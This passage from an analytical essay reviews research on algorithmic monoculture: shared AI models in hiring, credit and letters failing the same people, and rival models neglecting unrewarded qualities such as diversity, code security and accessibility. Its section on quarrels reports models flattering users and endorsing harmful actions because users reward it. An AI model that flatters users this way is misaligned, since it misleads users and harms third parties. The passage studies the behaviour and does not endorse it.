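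Jo and colleagues don't settle whether the models in HELM show monoculture. The models may be close to independent once difficulty is taken into account, or they may be so alike that adjusting for difficulty hides their similarity. They do find some monoculture on the Hugging Face leaderboard, which has a wider range of contributors. Its models fall into two clusters that seem to follow who made the models and which family they belong to. The clusters don't correspond to overall accuracy or to strengths in particular subjects.

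A null model with enough hidden factors can account for any agreement. Jo and colleagues therefore advise researchers to decide on theoretical grounds how much agreement the null model should be allowed to account for, to try several reasonable versions, and to investigate if the results differ. Letters are harder still, because nobody yet knows what a suitable null model for free text would look like.

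Agreement between models can still do harm when it arises because some cases are hard to judge. If every bank's model misjudges people with unusual careers for this reason, those people still can't borrow. The choice of null model affects whether one blames the shared model for this, but not how many people are rejected by every bank.

### What every model leaves out

Suppose ten companies' models each write 100 refusals, and none of the 1,000 letters explains how to appeal. Every pair of models agrees completely, but the simple null model predicts that too, so there is no excess agreement and the ratio H is 1. A correlation can't be calculated because no model's behavior varies from letter to letter. Item response theory doesn't help either, since it would treat explaining an appeal as an extremely hard item that any model could be expected to fail.

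Comparing models can miss partial neglect as well as total neglect. If each model independently explains appeals in 5% of its letters, two models will agree as often as the null model predicts. Ranking the models doesn't help, because they all have the same rate. Comparison can reveal neglect only where the models differ, for example if one explains appeals in 5% of letters and another in 60%.

The leaderboard studies could detect shared mistakes because they had an answer key. Checking letters would also require a standard from outside the models, such as a legal requirement or a test of whether readers can find the right office and deadline after reading the letter. Against such a standard, the ten models score zero, regardless of how much they agree. The check can be small, because if a model explained appeals in half its letters, the chance that ten letters in a row would omit them is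 about one in 1,000.

Letters by human clerks could also serve as the baseline, and Jo and colleagues note that some studies of monoculture do compare models with people. But the result depends on which people the researcher chooses. The models would look much worse for patients than a hospital whose clerks explained appeals in 60% of letters, but about the same as one whose clerks did so in 2%. If the clerks never explained appeals, the comparison would not reveal the neglect at all.

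An outside standard can also be wrong, and widespread agreement among models is sometimes a sign of it. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) compared 37 models on a test of more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong according to the answer key. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same answer, and in six of the seven the official answer was mistaken or more than one option was correct. In most of the 160, though, the answer key was right and the models were wrong. An auditor who finds that no model's letter meets a checklist item should confirm that the item belongs there. An item about the right to appeal, for example, doesn't apply to decisions that can't be appealed.

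A checklist also covers only what its writer thought of. An auditor who looks for appeal routes won't notice that none of the letters offers an interpreter, and neither will the hospital's managers. Someone comparing the letters might notice if one of the ten models offered an interpreter, but that requires at least one developer to provide something no customer pays for.

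## Whether shared components produce the same outcomes in practice

Institutions that share a foundation model can adapt it differently, for example by training it further or by writing a page of instructions. Either method could fill a gap in the shared model or leave it unfilled. Researchers have looked for the effects of shared components in laboratory experiments, a hiring vendor's records, and forecasts by people who could consult AI models. Most counted who got a bad result, which is easier than finding out what a result left out.

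### The first experiments

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues tested what they call the component-sharing hypothesis, that systems built from the same parts fail the same people more often. They measured the overlap in failures with a ratio, H, which equals 1 when the overlap matches what chance would produce.

They first tested shared training data. Using German credit records, they trained one model to predict whether a loan was good and another to predict whether it was large. They trained the two models either on the same people or on different people drawn at random from the same records. The error rates were nearly identical, but H was generally higher when the models shared training data. Results were similar for census data and a third dataset, with four kinds of model. There were exceptions, and the difference shrank as the samples grew, since two large random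 samples from the same records are much alike anyway.

Cohen and colleagues point out that retraining may remove errors caused by chance in training, but not errors caused by a sample that represents some people badly.

The results for shared foundation models were mixed. Bommasani and colleagues trained models to recognise whether a celebrity in a photograph was wearing earrings or a necklace. They built some from scratch and adapted others from CLIP, a foundation model trained on a much larger collection of images and text from the web. The hypothesis predicted that the models based on CLIP would have a higher H, but the models built from scratch did. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that the models trained only on the celebrity photographs had all picked up the same quirks from them, and that CLIP's broader training protected against this.

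The method of adapting the foundation model also affected H. An engineer can leave the model unchanged and train only a simple classifier on its output, which is called probing, or fine-tune the model, which may change all its parameters. Probing gave a higher H than fine-tuning, both for images and for text, where the foundation model was RoBERTa. But a third method, which changed less than 0.1% of RoBERTa's parameters, gave an H about as low as full fine-tuning. The share of parameters that two systems have in common therefore doesn't reliably predict how similar their failures will be. The text experiment included no models built without RoBERTa, so it can't show whether sharing RoBERTa raised H.

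Later papers tend to cite this work as if it had confirmed the hypothesis for foundation models too. Cohen and colleagues write that it supports the hypothesis and suggests that wide adoption of one foundation model worsens exclusion. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), a simulation of a freight market, credits it with documenting that independently deployed models give the same people the same decisions. The experiments support a similar claim for shared training data. For shared foundation models, the effect depended on how the model was adapted, and the one comparison with models built from scratch went against the hypothesis.

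Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) reports that Toups and colleagues then examined nine commercial systems for text, images and speech, from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, on 1.7 million pieces of data. Competing systems all succeeded or all failed on the same case more often than they would have if their errors were independent. When one system became more accurate, the improvement mostly helped people a competitor already served correctly.

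Hard cases could explain some of this overlap, but a smaller comparison with doctors suggests that difficulty doesn't explain all of it. On 656 images of skin conditions, three models' results overlapped more than expected for darker skin and slightly less than expected for lighter skin. Two dermatologists who judged the same images showed no such difference. But Toups and colleagues didn't know what data or models the commercial systems shared, so they couldn't tell whether shared components caused the overlap.

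### One vendor and 156 employers

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, by Bommasani and colleagues, provides the most detailed evidence from real decisions. It analyses pymetrics records from December 2018 to December 2022, covering 1,746 positions at the 156 employers.

Pymetrics works somewhat like a foundation model that many institutions adapt. Applicants play largely the same online games for every employer, and pymetrics reuses a person's results for any further application within 330 days. But each client picks at least 50 of its own employees who already do the job, and pymetrics trains a model to tell their game results from those of random people in its shared database. Some models served more than one employer, though very few applicants met the same model at two employers.

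The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If every position had that rejection rate and the decisions were independent, about 3% of people who applied for four positions would have received no recommendation (0.418⁴). The actual figure was 10%. For people who applied for ten positions, the same rough calculation gives about 0.02%, but 4% received no recommendation.

For a more careful baseline, Bommasani and colleagues multiply the rejection rates of the positions each person applied for, then average the results across people. The observed rate was above this baseline for every number of applications they examined. The 4% represents only about 21 of the 522 people who applied for exactly ten positions, so it is less certain than the 10%, which represents about 3,600 people.

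The same baseline closely matched the results of an earlier experiment by the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. It predicted that 57.7% of invented applicants with two applications would hear from neither employer, and 58.2% did not. For those with 16 applications, it predicted that 1.2% would hear from no employer, and the actual figure was 1.5%. Bommasani and colleagues infer that the extra overlap at pymetrics may be specific to centralised screening.

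That comparison is weaker than it looks. The economists designed their résumés to be about equally appealing, so the employers had few strong or weak candidates to agree about. Real applicants differ, and some may be a poor fit for most of the jobs they want. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the applicants were, and their baseline ignores differences between people, much as the simplest null model for test answers ignores differences between questions. People who get a job usually stop applying, so those who reach ten applications probably include unusually many people whom employers tend to turn down.

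A simulation avoids the problem of who keeps applying. At the researchers' request, pymetrics ran a random sample of past applicants through its models, whether or not they had applied for the jobs, and got usable results for 939 people and 495 models. Even the least successful applicant got recommendations from 52 models. The employers' choices of example employees evidently made a large difference, although the games and the applicants' results were the same.

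But nobody applies for 495 jobs, and if the least successful applicant had picked ten of them at random, the chance of ten rejections would have been about a third. Bommasani and colleagues therefore also drew models at random from a more realistic set for each person, namely the models that shared at least one applicant with a model the person had really faced. It took 25 applications for the share of people with no recommendation to fall below 0.1%, compared with 10 applications if the decisions had been independent. Sharing a vendor didn't shut anyone out completely, but it may have made applying widely much less useful.

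The study also found racial disparities that a vendor-wide average had hidden. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. American guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as grounds for scrutiny if the difference is statistically significant, so the combined figures pass. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.6% of positions failed this test for Black applicants, and those positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% and 15%. About 60% of applicants had not stated their race, and the study left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated it, so it probably missed some disparities.

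Combined figures can hide such gaps because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. If one model recommends 40% of Black applicants and 60% of White applicants, and another does the reverse, the combined rates can be equal. Combined figures could also hide differences in the letters. If half of a vendor's letters explain how to appeal, every client's letters might do so half the time, or half the clients might never mention appeals. An auditor would have to check each institution separately.

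These results may not apply to other kinds of software. The pymetrics models classify people by their game results, and a language model that reads résumés might behave differently. The records also end before language models were widely used. They contain recommendations rather than hires, so if the number of jobs is fixed, the overlap did not necessarily leave more people without work.

A more important difference from cases of neglect is that each client showed pymetrics what it wanted by choosing example employees, and the study measured the models' decisions on that same point. An institution that adapts a model to write letters gives no such guidance about appeals. Different institutions' letters might vary in tone and vocabulary but all leave out how to appeal. If so, neglect would produce more uniform results than those in the hiring records.

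### Using different language models

Employers might not get independent decisions even if they use different language models. In the simulated job market of *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, about 20% of applicants had no prospect of a job when 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model. That share rose only slightly when all the firms used models from one company or all used recent models, and much more when they all used the same model. On this evidence, sharing a model adds to exclusion, but much of the exclusion remains without it. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

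Part of the remaining similarity seems to come from post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten open models from ten providers before and after this stage. Each model chose between two invented applicants at a time for jobs in 76 occupations. After post-training, the models were better at picking people whose skills and education suited the job, and they agreed with one another much more. The share of applicants whom the models consistently rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. The models also became 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants, with the shift appearing in eight of the ten.

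Employers partly want agreement about skills, so not all of that rise is a failing. The age result is closer to neglect, since it makes the models worse in a way unrelated to matching skills to jobs. It also appeared in models from different companies, so a shared foundation model can't be the whole explanation.

Neither simulation lets employers react when they all pursue the same people. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, by contrast, prices, capacities and ratings respond to what the AI agents do. The agents' agreement was extreme on the first day, but whether it lasted depended on the market's institutions. If every agent picks the same carrier, for example, that carrier can run out of trucks. Nothing similar happens when every institution leaves the appeal route out of its letters, so there is less reason to expect the letters to start to differ.

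### What adaptation leaves in place

Some experiments come closer to testing neglected attributes because they study habits that models show without being asked. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained two foundation models separately on each of the two datasets that developers had used to turn them into assistants. They tested the resulting models for 32 biases familiar from human psychology, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Models with the same foundation had more similar biases than models with the same later training.

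This suggests that if two suppliers train the same foundation model on different correspondence, their models could still write letters with similar habits. But the effect was modest. Grouping the models by foundation scored 0.10 and grouping them by later training scored 0.03, on a scale from 0 (no separation between groups) to 1 (perfect separation). The models were also small by current standards.

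Many institutions never train a model and only give it instructions. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's gender stereotypes persist after this kind of adaptation. They gave models sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun, and asked which person the pronoun referred to. Each of four models associated nearly the same occupations with men or women after prompting as before, with correlations of at least 0.94. Earlier studies had mostly found that such biases don't carry over, but they fine-tuned older kinds of model and often measured bias differently before and after.

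Bias can shrink while a correlation stays high, and for some sentences the bias did shrink. Instructions cut the average bias of Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, from 28 to 7 percentage points on sentences where the grammar settled whom the pronoun meant. On sentences that left this open, the bias went from 46 to 49 points. We would expect this if instructions improve what the task specifies and the model's existing tendencies determine the rest. But the larger Llama 3 70B was less biased after prompting even on the open sentences, falling from 38 to 17 points, so a better model may improve more with the same instructions.

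Whether a habit persists may also depend on how the user words the request. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, asked four models to make 4,442 arbitrary choices, then repeated the requests in 30 everyday settings. One model always picked the monarch when asked for a random popular butterfly, and still picked it 93% of the time when the butterfly was for a purpose such as a birthday invitation. It picked 42 as its random number 73% of the time, but only 13% when the number was for a purpose such as a raffle ticket. On average, the models had a strong favourite for 53% of the questions, and only about a quarter of those favourites persisted when the setting changed.

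A hospital refusing treatment and a bank refusing a loan use the same model in different settings. If the model's tendency to leave out the appeal route depends on the setting, the hospital's letters might include the route by luck while the bank's don't, although neither institution asked for it. This is the best reason in these experiments to doubt that a shared model makes neglect uniform. However, leaving out a paragraph isn't the same as picking a butterfly, and Vo and colleagues didn't test omissions.

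The habits that did survive were harder to remove. When Vo and colleagues trained a model further to give more varied answers, the share of questions with a lasting favourite fell by 4.5 percentage points, while the share with a favourite that depended on the wording fell by 10.3 points. They also followed one family of models through its training and found that most of the lasting habits were already present in the foundation model. Later training added many more preferences, but nearly all of the new ones disappeared when the setting changed. If the omission of appeals is a lasting habit, a supplier who adds only a little training on medical letters may well not remove it.

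### From the model to the people who use it

In many offices, a person reads the model's draft before it goes out and could add what the model omitted. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) studied a similar step in forecasting by looking for signs that people had adopted errors that AI models share.

Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to estimate the probability of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical for human forecasters. Some of that correlation comes from how the errors are measured. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't), and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters with nothing in common except not knowing the answers would have a correlation of 1 if they both answered 50% to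 every question.

To see whether people had absorbed the models' errors, Spiro took 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. For each, Spiro compared the Metaculus community's forecast from before the launch with its first forecast after 1 February 2023. The forecasts had moved somewhat towards the models' answers, but they had also moved towards what eventually happened. After Spiro allowed for that, a forecast ten percentage points away from the models' answer moved only about a quarter of a point towards it, which could easily have been chance.

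This is weak evidence that the models had no influence. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it measured. Many of the later forecasts were also made only a few months after ChatGPT's launch, when few forecasters can have relied on it much, and the models Spiro questioned came out even later.

Spiro also compared the kinds of event that people and models overestimate. Before ChatGPT launched, the two patterns were already similar, with a correlation of 0.87 across five subject areas. On technology questions, for example, people and models both overestimated the chance of the event by about 25 percentage points. The similarity disappeared after the launch, but this may be noise because there were only 60 later questions. Spiro concludes that the models learned their biases from people. The models in the letters example may likewise omit the appeal route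 because they learned from letters by clerks who omitted it. If so, a hospital whose own clerks never mentioned appeals would see no change when it adopted the software.

Metaculus forecasters are also much better placed than most office staff to correct a model. As a group, they were more accurate than any of the three models, and the site tracks their accuracy, which gave them a reason to depart from a model's answer when they thought it was wrong. A clerk who checks a letter for mistakes will find none if it only leaves out the appeal route, and gets no credit for adding it.

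## Whether unrewarded attributes decline across rival models

The incentive view predicts that rival developers will neglect the same qualities in their models, even if they share nothing. Nobody seems to have checked this for appeal notices, but researchers have compared rival models on four qualities: regard for people outside the conversation, variety across users, the security of code, and the accessibility of web pages. In each case, many of the people who would benefit have little say in what developers get paid for. A quality can be poor in every company's models without getting worse, so showing a decline requires following models over time, not just comparing them with one another.

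### The other person in the quarrel

People often ask chatbots for advice about a quarrel with a friend, partner or colleague. The other person would benefit from an answer that considered both sides, but isn't the developer's customer and usually never sees the conversation. The user pays for the service, rates the replies and decides whether to come back.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models endorsed actions the user had taken or was considering. They tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, along with Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek models. On average, the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did.

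Some of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose 2,000 posts whose writers had lost the vote, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. Because every writer had lost, a model could only err in the writer's favour, so some of the 51% may be ordinary misjudgement. But the models also endorsed 47% of a separate set of potentially harmful actions, including pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work.

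Three experiments with 2,405 participants tested the effects of such advice. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or one that disapproved of what they had done. Those who talked to the flattering model felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The effects were larger in the two experiments with imaginary conflicts. None of the experiments had a neutral model, so part of the difference may come from the disapproving model making people more apologetic.

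Participants nevertheless preferred the flattering replies. They rated these replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to use the flattering model again. A developer that trains its model on users' ratings, or that wants users to return, therefore has a reason to make the model flatter them.

The third party is worse off here than in the letters example. The hospitals don't mind whether a letter mentions appeals, but these users reward replies that tend to leave the other person out. Cheng and colleagues found that the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective. In the two-task model, g would be high because working to please the user gets in the way of working on the other person's behalf.

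Four rival models all did worse when pressed to agree with the user, though by different amounts. *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026) reports a test on dementia care, where the patient is the third party. Each prompt had five versions that put increasing pressure on the model to agree, and the researchers scored the replies from 0 to 7 against ethical and practical criteria. From the mildest version to the strongest, GPT-5 dropped from 7.0 to 4.0, Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 5.2 to 3.2, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 5.4 to 1.6. Mistral Large showed the strongest effect of the four.

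However, sycophancy hasn't clearly grown over time. Every model tested in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) gave more considerations for the user's position than against it, but there has been no significant trend since 2024. According to *The Granularity Gap* (2026), the average sycophancy score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 to 1.83 between two generations, then fell to 1.48. The harm may also depend on the decision. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, even chatbots that the researchers had made more sycophantic didn't polarise people's choices.

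Models do much better on a narrower kind of sycophancy, agreeing with a false statement of fact. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports rates at or near 0% for four recent models on older tests of this kind. But when one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, answered ten requests for personal advice with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, it validated the user 80% of the time, compared with 30% for people. A prompt designed for ethical reasoning lowered the rate to 30%. Ten requests are far too few to measure a rate, but the contrast roughly fits the incentive view. Customers may notice when a model agrees with something false, and researchers have tested for this for years, but when a model sides with a user in a quarrel, the other person has no way to complain to the developer.

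### Variety that no single user sees

If 1,000 writers ask a model for a plot, each may get a good one, but readers may end up with 1,000 similar stories. Variety is a property of the whole set of answers, and no customer buys the whole set, so a developer can neglect variety without disappointing any one customer.

In an early experiment with 293 writers, Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that writers who could use plot ideas from an AI model produced more creative stories, but those stories were more alike than the ones people wrote without AI. *Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect in human-AI collaborative ideation* extends the experiment with 300 plots generated using ten different personas. Stories by writers who had access to these plots kept their diversity. AI can evidently supply varied plots when asked, so the stories in the first experiment were alike at least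 partly because nobody had asked for variety.

The finding has held up. In *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies and found that AI made people's work slightly more alike, with a stronger effect when the task left less room for different answers. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the average effect at 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity follows a bell curve, about 63% of work made with AI would be more uniform than the average work made without it. These studies mostly compare people who use AI with people who don't, so they don't show whether work would be more varied if people used rival models.

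Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, compared the models themselves. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, and worded the request for each topic in 200 ways. They then split the answers into 70 million claims, grouped the claims that meant the same thing, and calculated an effective number of different claims:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of claims in group i. If a model makes four different claims equally often, D is 4. If it makes one of them 70% of the time and the other three 10% of the time each, D is about 2.6, because its readers will mostly see the same claim.

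Every model was less varied than the top 40 or so results of a Google search. GPT-5 came closest, with an average D of 2,621, compared with at least 3,110 for the search. (The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) describes GPT-5 as 18.7% less varied than the search, but from these figures the search is 18.7% more varied than GPT-5, which makes GPT-5 15.7% less varied.) Over about three years of releases, variety had increased in three of the four model families, the exception being Alibaba's Qwen.

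If nobody rewards variety, its increase may be partly a by-product of other things customers want. Letting a model consult web pages raised its D by about 70%, and customers have other reasons to want web access, such as more up-to-date answers. But larger models, which are usually more capable, were less varied than smaller ones. Pursuing what customers pay for can therefore increase or reduce variety.

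These scores also don't show whether rival models leave out the same claims. If two models each cover half of the claims that a web search covers, a person who consults both could learn all of those claims or only the half they would learn from one model.

### Code that works but isn't secure

Companies that buy code care about security, so it is at least partly rewarded. But they can see at once whether a program works, and may not learn for years that an attacker can break into it. Part of the loss falls on other people, such as those whose data the attacker steals. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, add that developers present new models mainly by reporting scores that measure whether the models' code works.

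Santos de Moura and colleagues followed seven families of models through three releases each. With the cheaper versions, that made 32 models, each of which wrote 100 programs for each of 119 tasks. The prompts involved security but didn't mention it. One test checked whether a program did its job and another attacked it. The gap between the two results is the share of programs that work but aren't secure:

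gap = (share that work) − (share that work and are secure)

The gap narrowed in every family on at least one of the study's two versions of this measure, but did not close in any. Among the newest flagship models, it ranged from 0.13 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.28 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's gap had been 0.30 two releases earlier.

Google's gap barely changed, but the share of its working programs that were insecure fell. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a working program 69% of the time and had a gap of about 0.31, so roughly 45% of its working programs were insecure. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a working program 94% of the time, and about 30% of those were insecure. A customer who uses every working program without checking its security will therefore install nearly as many insecure programs as before, along with many more secure ones.

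Under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1, an attribute that nobody rewards would be at its minimum, but security is clearly above that. Developers may reward security somewhat, or it may improve as models get better at programming in general. Santos de Moura and colleagues also point out that the test's tasks may have been in newer models' training data, which could inflate the improvement.

Some weaknesses have hardly improved. A program that copies a user's message into a log should first remove any line breaks, because an attacker can use them to add false entries. Nearly all working programs left the line breaks in, whichever model family and release they came from. Web programs have a similar weakness when they copy a user's text into the header of a reply. Almost every model failed there too, though OpenAI's GPT-5 got it right in more than half of its working programs. OpenAI's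 next flagship lost part of that gain.

Removing line breaks takes one step, so a lack of skill is an unlikely explanation. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) supports this. It tested three recent agents, which used GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that a general instruction to follow good security practice made the code of all three substantially more secure. At least part of the insecurity was therefore neglect, by the criterion in the paper on Codex.

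Santos de Moura and colleagues infer from the uniform failures that the whole field has a blind spot, but the failures don't show where it came from. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) notes that models learn both secure and insecure habits from large collections of open-source code, and rival developers use much of the same code. Models also copy the code they are working with. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, agents wrote less secure code when the surrounding code was insecure.

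### Web pages that some visitors can't use

A blind visitor may use software that reads web pages aloud, but the software works badly on a page with unlabelled buttons. A visitor with poor eyesight may be unable to read pale grey text on white. These visitors don't commission the page, and the company that does may never hear from them. WebAIM, a web accessibility organisation, argues that such barriers persist partly because many organisations easily overlook how they affect disabled people.

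Every year WebAIM runs an automated check on the home pages of a million popular websites. The table combines figures from WebAIM (2024) and WebAIM (2025) with the 2026 results. The 2026 number of page elements comes from Priority Pixels' *Web accessibility is getting worse according to the 2026 WebAIM Million report*, and the 2026 share of pages with a detected failure comes from Ott's *This, Still Not for Everyone* (2026).

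| Year | Errors per page | Elements per page | Errors per 100 elements | Pages with a detected failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 50.0 | 1,050 | 4.8 | 96.3% |
| 2024 | 56.8 | 1,173 | 4.8 | 95.9% |
| 2025 | 51.0 | 1,257 | 4.1 | 94.8% |
| 2026 | 56.1 | 1,437 | 3.9 | 95.9% |

Accessibility errors per page rose by 10% in 2026. WebAIM attributes the rise partly to third-party code and "automated or AI-assisted coding practices", as quoted in Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement*. This suggests but does not establish that AI is making the web less accessible.

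The 2026 rise only returned the average to about its 2024 level. If AI caused the rise, that still leaves the fall in errors in 2025 to explain, when many programmers already used AI. Pages have also grown, and errors per 100 elements fell in both years. WebAIM warns against relying on that ratio, because adding harmless elements to a page lowers it without fixing any errors. It also says that a new sample of websites and more thorough tests may account for some of the changes between 2023 and 2024. Ott suggests that a statistician would probably attribute the changes in the last column to normal variation. None of these figures separates pages written by AI from pages written by people.

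The survey contains some evidence about incentives and shared components, though it has little to do with AI. In 2025, pages with .gov addresses averaged 19.6 errors, compared with 51 for all pages. WebAIM saw a similar difference in 2024 as a sign that regulation and support help. But government pages probably also carry fewer ads, and pages with ad systems tended to have more errors. Pages built with Bootstrap, a free set of ready-made page parts, had 12.2 more errors than pages without it, but WebAIM couldn't tell whether Bootstrap introduced them.

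*The AI Model Accessibility Checker* (AIMAC) avoids some of these problems by testing the models directly. In early 2026 its leaderboard covered 37 models from 12 companies. Each model had built 28 kinds of web page from prompts that didn't mention accessibility. AIMAC gives penalty points for faults that an automated checker finds, so a perfect score is 0. The best model, OpenAI's GPT 5.2 Pro, scored 2.77 and the worst, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 10.65.

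Because the scores vary so widely, a website's owner could gain a lot by changing models. Changing companies is less reliable. OpenAI's GPT 5 Mini scored 7.62, and Anthropic's expensive Claude Opus 4.5 scored 7.06, while its cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 4.47. Difficulty of measurement doesn't explain Google's result, since Google distributes a free website checker built on the testing engine that AIMAC used.

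The models did share their most common fault, text with too little contrast, which made up 83% of the detected violations. WebAIM found the same fault on 79% of home pages in 2025, and the models may well have learned it from such pages. The models may still do better than human designers. AIMAC's *Technology and Computing* reports 77% fewer detected faults on the models' pages than on real home pages in that field, although the two counts come from different checkers, and a demonstration page has no advertisements or old code.

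### Falling short without getting worse

None of the four qualities declines steadily across rival models. Variety and security have improved in most families, and sycophancy has stayed about level. The evidence therefore supports the prediction that unrewarded attributes remain below what the people affected would want, but not the stronger prediction that they keep falling as models become more capable.

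The two-task model fits this evidence better than Theorem 1 does, because it allows work on a rewarded quality to help an unrewarded one. Security has improved, probably helped by general programming skill, though customers also value security to some extent. Models have improved much less on sycophancy, and users prefer flattery. But four qualities are too few to establish a pattern. Researchers also tend to study qualities they suspect models handle badly, so unrewarded attributes that models handle well are probably missing from the evidence.

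Rival models can also differ overall but share a specific weakness. The newest flagships differ by a factor of two in their overall security gap, which gives a buyer a real choice. But they are almost identical on log entries, so an attacker who exploits that weakness can expect to find it in whichever model the buyer chose. Similarly, one vendor's letters might be much clearer and kinder than another's, while both omit the appeal route.

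### Separating a shared incentive from shared training data

The best way to tell whether rival models share a failing because of similar rewards or similar training text is to find an attribute that only one developer has started to reward.

Suppose one developer wins a contract that pays for appeal information, and the share of its letters that include the appeal route goes from 5% to 60%. Some of that rise might have happened anyway, as models improved. The rivals' letters show roughly how much. If theirs went from 5% to 15% over the same period, the estimated effect of the reward is

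(60 − 5) − (15 − 5) = 45 percentage points

The developer might also have released a more thorough model for some other reason. One check is to look at an attribute that still earns no reward, such as the offer of an interpreter. If the share of letters offering one rose from 5% to 50% for the first developer and from 5% to 15% for its rivals, greater thoroughness could account for 35 of the 45 points, leaving 10 for the reward.

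A large effect would show that a reward can overcome whatever habits the models learned from old letters. It wouldn't prove that the models left out the appeal route because nobody rewarded including it, but a buyer who wants it in its letters could still act on the result. If a well-paid developer tried to include it and failed, the training data or a lack of skill would be the more likely obstacle.

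The closest example in the evidence is GPT-5's improvement on web headers. Most rivals didn't improve on headers, and GPT-5 didn't improve on logs, although both faults come from leaving line breaks in a user's text. A general improvement in skill can't easily explain such a narrow gain. But Santos de Moura and colleagues don't identify what OpenAI changed, and the benchmark has only a few tasks for each weakness.

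Even if OpenAI had simply added better examples to its training data, that wouldn't show that the data, rather than incentives, explains the unsafe headers. Developers choose much of what they train on, and one that wanted its models to write safer headers would probably start by adding examples. The models may have picked up the bad habit from old code, but no developer has had enough incentive to remove it.

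Sycophancy may soon allow a better test, because some developers now have reasons to reduce it. OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to ChatGPT in 2025, and Anthropic scores its models for sycophancy before releasing them. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's average score fell from 1.77 for Claude Opus 5 to 1.60 for Opus 5.5, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. Testing whether the scoring caused this drop would require scores on the same scale for rival models and for Anthropic's models from before the scoring began. Anthropic defines sycophancy as unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition, so a model could reduce all three and still not mention the other person in a user's quarrel.

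Researchers would have to make any such comparison fairly soon after the reward changed. A test that works well at one company may become a public benchmark that every company trains for, and models can learn from text that other models wrote. Both would spread the improvement to rivals and make the reward seem less effective than it was.

Programming languages allow the opposite comparison, in which the models and presumably the rewards are the same but the material differs. In one task, Santos de Moura and colleagues had models write programs to check a digital signature. In Go, 73% of working programs did this insecurely, compared with 4% in Python. The Python library does not run unless the programmer names a method of checking, and nearly every model named a safe one. But when the task was to load a common type of data file, 80% of working Python programs were insecure, mostly because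 they used an unsafe loader that the prompt had supplied. In JavaScript, where the loader is safe by default, none were.

These differences show that a shared component can cause or prevent the same failing in rival models without any change in what their developers get paid for. Here the component is a software library, which the AI companies don't have to control. A hospital could similarly use a letter template that won't print until someone fills in the office and deadline for appeals, whichever model writes the rest.

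## Whether correlated neglect does more harm than scattered neglect

Institutions may neglect the same attribute because competing models share a failing or because they all use one model. This makes their neglect correlated, but not necessarily more harmful. Ten institutions may do the same damage whether they neglect an attribute for one common reason or for ten separate ones. Which kind of neglect does more harm depends on how quickly harm grows as more institutions neglect the attribute, and on whether one institution's model affects what the others' models do.

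### One hundred institutions

Suppose each of 100 institutions has a 10% chance of leaving the appeal route out of its letters. If they use separate, independent models, usually between 5 and 15 of them will leave it out. If they all use one model, there is a 90% chance that none leaves it out and a 10% chance that all 100 do. The expected number is 10 in both cases.

If each institution's omission harms only its own readers, the expected harm is also the same. Sharing makes the total much harder to predict, but in both cases a reader picked at random has a 10% chance of getting a letter without the appeal route.

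Sharing raises the expected harm if omissions make one another worse. Suppose people can learn how to appeal from either of two institutions, such as a council and an advice charity, and suffer only if both leave this information out. Ten neglectful institutions form 45 pairs and 100 form 4,950, which is 110 times as many, so harm grows roughly with the square of the number of neglectful institutions.

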